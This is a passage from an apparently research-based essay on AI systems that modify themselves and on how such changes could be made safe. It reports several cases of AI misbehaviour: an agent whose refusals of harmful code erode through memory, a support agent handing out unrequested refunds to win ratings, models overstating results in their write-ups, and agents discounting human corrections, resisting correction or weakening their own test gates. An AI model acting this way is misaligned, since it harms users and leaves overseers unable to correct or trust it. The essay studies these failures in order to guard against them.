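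### Models that write their own training data

Changing a scaffold leaves the model's knowledge and basic skills intact. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) went further in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in which a model helps change its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and the researchers train a copy of the model on the notes. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If it does well, the researchers train the original model to write more notes like those.

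The model, which has 7 billion weights, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on the passages. Training it on the passages raised its score only to 33.5%. Training it on its own notes raised the score to 39.7%, and after two rounds of learning to write better notes, it reached 47%. Training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

In a second experiment, a smaller model had to choose how to train itself to solve visual puzzles. At first, only 20% of its choices led to a correct solution, but 72.5% did after it had learned from its successes. These figures come from eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve if it chose well. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can learn to make better changes to itself if it gets quick feedback on each one.

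The changes also did damage that this feedback did not detect. As the model learned one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, though it did not collapse. A change could pass the test while making the model forget earlier passages, because the test covered only the new one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest also penalizing changes that lower scores on earlier material. That would protect what the test covers, which may be only a small part of what the model knows.

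### Agents that change while they run

In nearly all of these experiments, the system changes a copy of itself or a successor, and the researchers test the result before anything depends on it. A broken copy wastes some computing time but leaves the original unaffected. The fragility argument is about a mind that must keep running with the errors it introduces into itself, so these experiments only partly test the argument.

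Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues introduced in 2024, alters its own code while it is running, a technique that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls monkey patching. Yin and colleagues let it try to improve itself 100 times at a set of school mathematics problems. Its performance dropped temporarily in 92 of the runs. Four runs ended in a crash, and in 14 the agent finished worse than it had started. The agent could see its test scores and error messages, and usually managed to repair the damage. Self-correction seems to have mattered more than tolerance of changes to its code, because hardly any run avoided a harmful change.

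Live-SWE-agent, a more recent system that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers, writes new tools for itself during a software task. This is probably less risky, since a new tool can be useless without damaging the parts that already work.

An agent can also change its behavior just by remembering what it has done. Shuai Shao and colleagues tested several kinds of self-changing agents in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). One, built on a large Qwen model, refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code at first, but only 54.4% after it had stored memories of its earlier work, although its weights had not changed. In another example, a customer service agent learned from its records that refunds earned good ratings, and began offering refunds to people who had not asked for them.

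Like emergent misalignment, this is mostly not a failure of reasoning, though the refund agent did draw a poor conclusion from its experience. It treated a good rating as the purpose of the job, much as EURISKO rated a name on a list as if it were a discovery.

### AI systems doing AI research

AI research done by AI systems is a broader form of self-modification. An AI that finds a better way to train models could improve its successors more than any change to a scaffold would. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to search for better programs, had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, shortening the training by about 1%.

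In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a simple research loop in which an AI agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps the change if the new model predicts text better. Over about two days, the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they reduced the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

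About 97% of the changes did not help, but the training code still improved because the loop discarded them. Self-improvement can work despite a low success rate when tests are quick, reliable and need few resources, and when failures do not harm the researcher.

Current models can be very good at deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments, which a separate coding agent ran, and drew the conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

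Inventing a new method has proved harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

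The two results are compatible. *TasteVal* measures how efficiently a model learns from experiments, while Epoch AI asked different models for one particular kind of breakthrough. A researcher can be excellent at choosing the next experiment and still miss an important idea.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. An AI that chose which changes to adopt by reading its own overstated reports would keep some that had no effect, even if it reasoned well about everything else. Karpathy's loop instead keeps a change only if the measured score improves.

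## When self-modification compounds errors, and what would make it safe

Most of the self-improving programs relied on tests to reject bad changes. Theorists have also studied agents that can replace their own way of making decisions at any time, without such tests. A perfectly rational agent would come to no harm by its own standards, but one that makes slight errors in its choices could eventually lose everything it was trying to achieve.

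### Perfectly rational agents

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, modeled an agent that makes two choices at every step. It chooses an action, and it chooses the *policy* it will follow from the next step on, meaning a complete rule for what to do in any situation. Nothing limits or punishes these changes. What the agent does with its freedom depends on how it evaluates the future:

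- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goals it will have at the time. If it plays chess through a faulty text interface, it might find a command that resets its goals so that every outcome counts as perfect. It would use the command and stop caring about chess.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals, but predicts it as if it would keep its present policy whatever it installed. Changing itself and leaving itself alone look equally good, so it might wreck its own circuits by accident.
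- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goals and takes into account what the new policy would do. As a chess player, it would see that a version of itself satisfied with any result would lose games, so it would leave its goals alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless to a realistic agent that chooses perfectly. If its first policy is the best one by its present goals and beliefs, every later policy will choose equally well in the situations the agent actually meets. The agent would not install a policy that would choose badly in a situation it might meet, because it would expect less from that policy than from its current one. It might still install a policy that would act foolishly in situations that never come up. Bill Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one of the best policies for such an agent does not modify itself. The newer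 theorem covers all the best policies, however they break ties.

The theorem assumes an agent that knows exactly what each change will do, so it does not refute the fragility claim, which is about minds that don't know this. Someone who enlarges his frontal cortex and assumes he will go on thinking as he does now is closer to the ignorant agent.

The agent's present goals and beliefs may also be bad. A realistic agent with the wrong goals will resist its designers' attempts to correct them. It may delete any habit of exploring, because trying things at random usually seems wasteful given its current beliefs. Leike and Hutter's do-nothing agent would have good reason to remove such a habit before it could learn that there was no trap.

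### Small errors of choice

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent always chooses perfectly. The agent can gain between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and it *discounts* the future, so a unit counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a unit one step away is worth 0.99 now, and a unit a hundred steps away about 0.37. One unit at every step forever is worth 1/(1 – γ), or 100, which is the most the agent's future can be worth.

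The agent's errors also have a limit, ε. Its first choice, with everything that follows from it, is worth at most ε less than the best possible choice. Tětek and colleagues proved that by step t the agent's modifications can have cost it, on average, as much as

min(ε / γ^(t – 1), 1/(1 – γ))

and no more. This loss is the value the agent could still have obtained from step t onward minus the value it will obtain, both measured at step t. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the limit is about 0.027 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501. Near step 918 it reaches the maximum of 100, so the agent may by then be throwing away its whole future.

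The limit grows because of discounting. A loss of 100 at step 918 counts for slightly less than 0.01 at step 1, so the agent's first choice can allow that loss and stay within the permitted error. It could, for example, install a policy that works perfectly for 917 steps and then does nothing. An agent that can't modify itself has to choose again at step 918, and that choice is within 0.01 of the best value achievable from that step.

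The table shows when the worst case can arrive for different discount factors.

| Discount factor | Most the agent can lose | Step at which it can lose everything, if ε = 0.01 | The same, if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 67 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 918 | 1,376 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | About 11,500 | About 16,100 |

Making the agent a hundred times more accurate lengthens the time before the worst case by only about 50%. Making it more patient helps much more. An agent that doesn't care about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standards, even in the worst case. But designers often make an agent discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computing power, so they do care about the loss.

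The formula also averages over possible outcomes, so a small average loss can include a rare disaster. With the same γ of 0.99 and ε of 0.01, the agent could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 99 units at the next step, because the average loss is less than 0.01.

Tětek and colleagues found that other kinds of imperfection don't grow in this way. They considered agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, wrong beliefs or too steep a discount rate. Such an agent judges every change by the same mistaken standard, so its later versions do as well by that standard as the first one did. Self-modification doesn't make the mistake worse, but the agent has no reason to correct it.

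However, a small error in beliefs can do great damage even without self-modification. If the agent's value for each outcome is off by 0.01, it loses at most 2 units out of 100. If instead the probabilities it assigns to what it will see next can be off by 0.01 at every step, it loses at most 99.5 units, and the worst-case loss is at least half of that.

### What the worst case leaves out

The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They show that an agent can come close to the worst case in a very simple world, where one action always earns a unit and the other earns nothing. An agent has to be unlucky or perverse to install a policy that switches to the worthless action, and real errors would presumably be less systematic. Their agent can also make any change to itself at any time, and nobody outside it steps in to repair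 it. They add that the agent might be more cautious if it knew how error-prone it was, though its reasoning about that would contain errors too.

In the fragility argument, the danger is that a damaged mind will judge its next change worse. The theorem describes a different danger, in which the error of the first choice can account for the whole loss because that choice determines which policies come later. The proof doesn't require each version to be a worse judge than the last.

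The danger in the fragility argument would be serious if a mind's existing faults caused new ones faster than it could repair them, because errors would then compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that each change to a mind introduces one new fault on average, and that every existing fault causes another 0.05 faults by impairing the mind's judgment. If the mind also repairs 10% of its faults between changes, the number of faults levels off at 20. If it repairs only 3%, the number grows without limit and passes 300 within a hundred changes. A modest improvement in self-correction, or a little outside help, can therefore determine whether a mind keeps a small, stable number of flaws or falls apart.

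### Proving that a change is safe

A mind that changes itself many times needs each change to be extremely reliable. If each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the mind, the chance of surviving a billion changes is about 37%. A proof doesn't carry a separate risk of this kind. If its axioms are true and every step is valid, its conclusion holds however many other proofs the mind relies on. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he imagined an AI making a billion successive upgrades to itself.

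*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite its own program. One part of its initial program deals with the world, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its program, the known properties of its surroundings, and the value it is designed to maximize, which takes computing time into account. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would yield more value than keeping the present one. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the searcher.

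Before Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its program, it must prove that the change is worth more than keeping the current program, which would go on searching for something better. It therefore won't accept a small improvement if waiting for a larger one would be worth more. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine's changes are globally optimal and that, unlike evolution, it can't get stuck at a local optimum. But the changes are optimal only relative to its axioms, resources and initial search method. If an axiom about the world is false, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

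Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must also ignore any improvement that it can't prove worthwhile, and he acknowledges that in some environments it would never find a proof. He thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since people can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That is hard to accept, because Karpathy's research loop found useful changes without proving anything, and engineers routinely improve neural networks without being able to prove that a new design will work. Requiring proof would have stopped EURISKO from making its buggy edits to its own code, but probably also from making most of its useful discoveries.

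### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty, which arises even for a mind with unlimited time to look for proofs. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved the action safe. It wants to replace itself with a cleverer successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, or it would hardly need a cleverer one. It would like to reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

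The AI cannot justify the assumption that whatever its successor proves is true. Because both use the same logic, the AI would have to prove that its own logic never proves anything false. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that this is impossible for any consistent logic strong enough to do arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can show that its proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. To approve its successor, the AI would therefore have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe.

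A special case shows where the problem comes from. If the AI could prove "if I ever prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could conclude that it will never prove that 0 = 1, because 0 isn't 1. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic of this kind can do that.

The AI can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker logic. If the AI has an extra axiom stating that the weaker logic proves only truths, it can trust whatever the successor proves. But the successor must give its own successor a still weaker logic. An AI that starts with a hundred such axioms could approve a hundred generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

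Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline in some simple settings. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if an agent can use them to reason about its own reasoning, and offers two that do not. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent can sometimes prove that a safety proof will exist later instead of proving safety directly. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers forbidding the successor to act, so that it only looks for proofs. The original AI could then check each proof without trusting the successor. For a single mind, this could mean letting it rewrite how it finds proofs but not the part that checks them and acts on them.

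It is also unclear how much the obstacle matters to minds that don't rely on proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this to sketch proofs that certain agents would never prefer to modify themselves. They assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. An agent that picks its entire policy in advance then has nothing to gain from self-modification, because some policy without self-modification would lead to the same behavior. They find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that has planned everything in advance has no later self to trust.

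Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that makes one choice at a time and may fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. To show that such an agent would not modify itself, they first had to make what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it never falls into a trap like this one. They then tried to replace this with more limited assumptions.

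In the model, a self-modification forces the agent to take particular actions in particular situations, and never makes it a better reasoner. The model can therefore show why a mind might not want to tamper with its later choices, but not how it could safely become more intelligent.

### Testing changes without fooling oneself

A mind that can't prove a change is good can test it instead. But if it keeps changing itself to do better on its tests, it may lose the ability to learn anything reliable from them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when this happens in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (earlier titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*).

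One example is a program that learns to label points on a line as positive or negative. It fits a *polynomial*, a formula built from powers of x, and labels each point by whether the result is above or below zero. The highest power is the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between negative and positive only once along the line, while one of degree 9 can switch nine times, which is enough to match any labels on ten points. If someone chose those labels by tossing a coin, the program could get all ten right and still be right only half the time on new points.

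Now suppose the program can raise the degree whenever this improves its fit to the data. A higher-degree formula can do everything a lower-degree one can, so the best fit never gets worse. Each change seems helpful, or at least harmless, but the program eventually becomes able to match any data, so a good fit is no longer evidence that its formula is right.

*Capacity* is a measure of this flexibility. Wang and colleagues use the largest number of examples for which a set of rules can match every possible pattern of labels, which is ten for polynomials of degree 9. They call a set of rules learnable if, whatever the source of the data, enough examples guarantee that the learner ends up close to the best rule in the set. They proved that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything it could turn itself into.

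The limit has to apply to all the reachable rules together, because an agent that can switch to any of infinitely many versions of itself may be able to match anything, even if each version contains only one rule and so has no flexibility. An agent that only changes how it searches a fixed set of rules doesn't add to its capacity. In this respect, the polynomial program can safely switch to a faster fitting method but can't safely raise the degree.

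Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. A change must pass both:

- The new version must beat the old one on separate test data by more than chance could explain, plus a fixed margin.
- The new version must stay within a set of rules whose capacity is small enough for the amount of data available. The agent has to fix this set before it looks at the test data.

Suppose that test scores are accurate to within two percentage points and the margin is one point. The old version might be two points better than its score and the new one two points worse, so the new version has to score at least five points higher to ensure that its true error rate is at least one point lower. An agent that starts with an error rate of 30%, when the best rule in the set has 10%, can make at most 20 such changes. It can reuse the same test data each time because the two-point allowance for chance covers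 every rule in the set.

However, the agent must refuse many real improvements. A change that is three points better will usually fail the first gate, and a much better design may lie outside the set. The guarantee also assumes that all the data come at random from one unchanging source, which isn't true of a mind whose actions affect what it sees. Because the guarantee covers even the worst possible source of data, an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still be able to learn. Large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they are flexible enough to memorize random labels. Engineers also lack a good way to calculate the capacity of a complicated agent that changes several parts of itself at once.

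The two gates work only if the agent can't weaken them. An agent trying to raise its score has a reason to lower the margin or raise the limit on capacity, and to weaken any further gate that guards the first two. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and suggest either keeping the gates fixed or placing them outside the agent's control. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on trustworthy successors, likewise favored studying AIs that learn under a fixed top level, which might make good behavior easier to prove. Lenat did much the same when he protected a small part of EURISKO from the rest.

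### Keeping copies and going back

Tests don't have to be perfect if a mind keeps a copy of itself and returns to it whenever a change fails them. Suppose 10% of attempted changes are harmful and the tests catch 95% of those. Then only 0.5% of attempted changes cause lasting harm, so the chance that 100 of them cause no lasting harm is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Without tests, it would be 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000.

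This is a huge improvement, but the risk still accumulates with each attempt. After 1,000 attempts with the same tests, the chance of no lasting harm is only about 0.7%. To raise it to 90%, the tests would have to catch 99.9% of harmful changes. A second test that catches 95% would reduce the number missed by a factor of 20 if its errors were independent of the first's, but it would add nothing if both missed the same faults. A mind can also attempt fewer changes and choose them more carefully, since it does not need a billion upgrades to become much more capable.

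The calculation assumes that a test could detect every harmful change when it is made, but some faults appear only later. A change might affect how a mind plans for rare emergencies, or make it slightly worse at learning from new kinds of evidence. If the mind goes back to a copy from before the fault, it loses what it has learned since, unless it kept a separate record that the fault did not corrupt.

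Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a fault of this kind in an agent that learns both from success at its tasks and from people's corrections. As the agent modifies itself, it gives less and less weight to the corrections. If each change reduced that weight by 5%, only about 8% of it would remain after 50 changes. The agent would still be good at its tasks, so a test of its skills would not reveal the fault, and nobody would notice it until they tried to correct the agent.

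The same could happen to the weight a mind gives to any unwelcome evidence. The idea isn't far-fetched, since ordinary neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training without anyone intending it. A tester can look for the fault by giving a copy of the mind a correction whose proper effects are known, and checking whether the copy also applies it to related cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose tests like this, and suggest reserving part of an agent's capacity for learning from future corrections.

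A change that impairs the mind's ability to test later changes is more dangerous. Suppose the mind runs its own tests and wrongly accepts a change that reduces the share of harmful changes it catches from 95% to 50%. Each later attempt is then ten times as likely to cause lasting harm, and the chance of getting through the next 100 without any falls from 61% to about 0.6%. The mind may not notice, because it now sees fewer failures and could take that as a sign of progress.

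An unmodified copy can judge the change instead. The change can't affect this copy, which can restore itself if the new version fails. The Darwin Gödel Machine had similar protection because its tests stayed the same while its agents changed. But an old copy may be too limited to judge a much cleverer successor, especially on questions where it couldn't recognize a good answer. A high score may also fail to predict what changes the successor will make in turn, as Wenyi Wang and colleagues found with the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

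Restoring the old version also depends on who controls the copies. The new version may not want to restore it if its own goals have changed, or may not see the need if its reasoning is damaged. It is safer if the old version resumes automatically after a trial period and the new one takes over only if the old one approves. Someone with an enlarged frontal cortex couldn't do this, because nobody can save a copy of a living human brain.

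### Denying a mind access to itself

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought a mind might be safer if it had little direct control over its own workings. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he points out that people who could control their pleasure systems could feel the pleasure of success without succeeding at anything, and would then have little reason to do anything else. The chess player that sets its own goals to "always satisfied" makes the same mistake.

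Minsky later extended the argument to other kinds of self-control. According to *The Single Self idea keeps us from wasting time about difficult questions* (2008), a reader's notes on his work, he wondered why people have to bribe or shame themselves into finishing a task instead of just deciding to want to. He answered that direct control would be too dangerous. If one part of a mind could take over the rest, a person absorbed in a problem might switch off hunger or fear and die. Minsky supposed, plausibly but without direct evidence, that this had happened to some people in the past and that their genes did not survive.

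People also get by without knowing much about how their minds work. In his 1984 epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky remarks that people drive themselves to work without knowing how they themselves work, and that without education a brain wouldn't even know that brains exist. He also warns that the "ultimate risk" comes from designing self-enhancing programs, because a slight mistake in their design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. His warning is about the programs' goals rather than whether they would still reason well.

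Everitt and colleagues' theorem shows that access to oneself is not always dangerous, since a realistic agent could reset its goals but chooses not to. But the theorem assumes that a single set of goals governs every decision, while Minsky thought of a mind as a collection of parts with different goals. Such a mind can harm itself even if each part judges a change accurately by its own goals, because a change that benefits one part may harm another. Minsky's argument is therefore stronger for people, and for AI systems made of many competing agents, than for the agents in the theorem.

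Denying a mind access to its own workings also prevents it from repairing them, so it has to depend on someone else to notice its faults. Much of the protection Minsky wanted comes from restricting what a mind can change rather than what it can see. A mind could be allowed to inspect every part of itself and propose any repair, as long as a judge that the repair wouldn't alter had to approve it first. This could be too slow in an emergency, so the mind might need permission to switch off a faulty part at once and wait for approval before replacing it.
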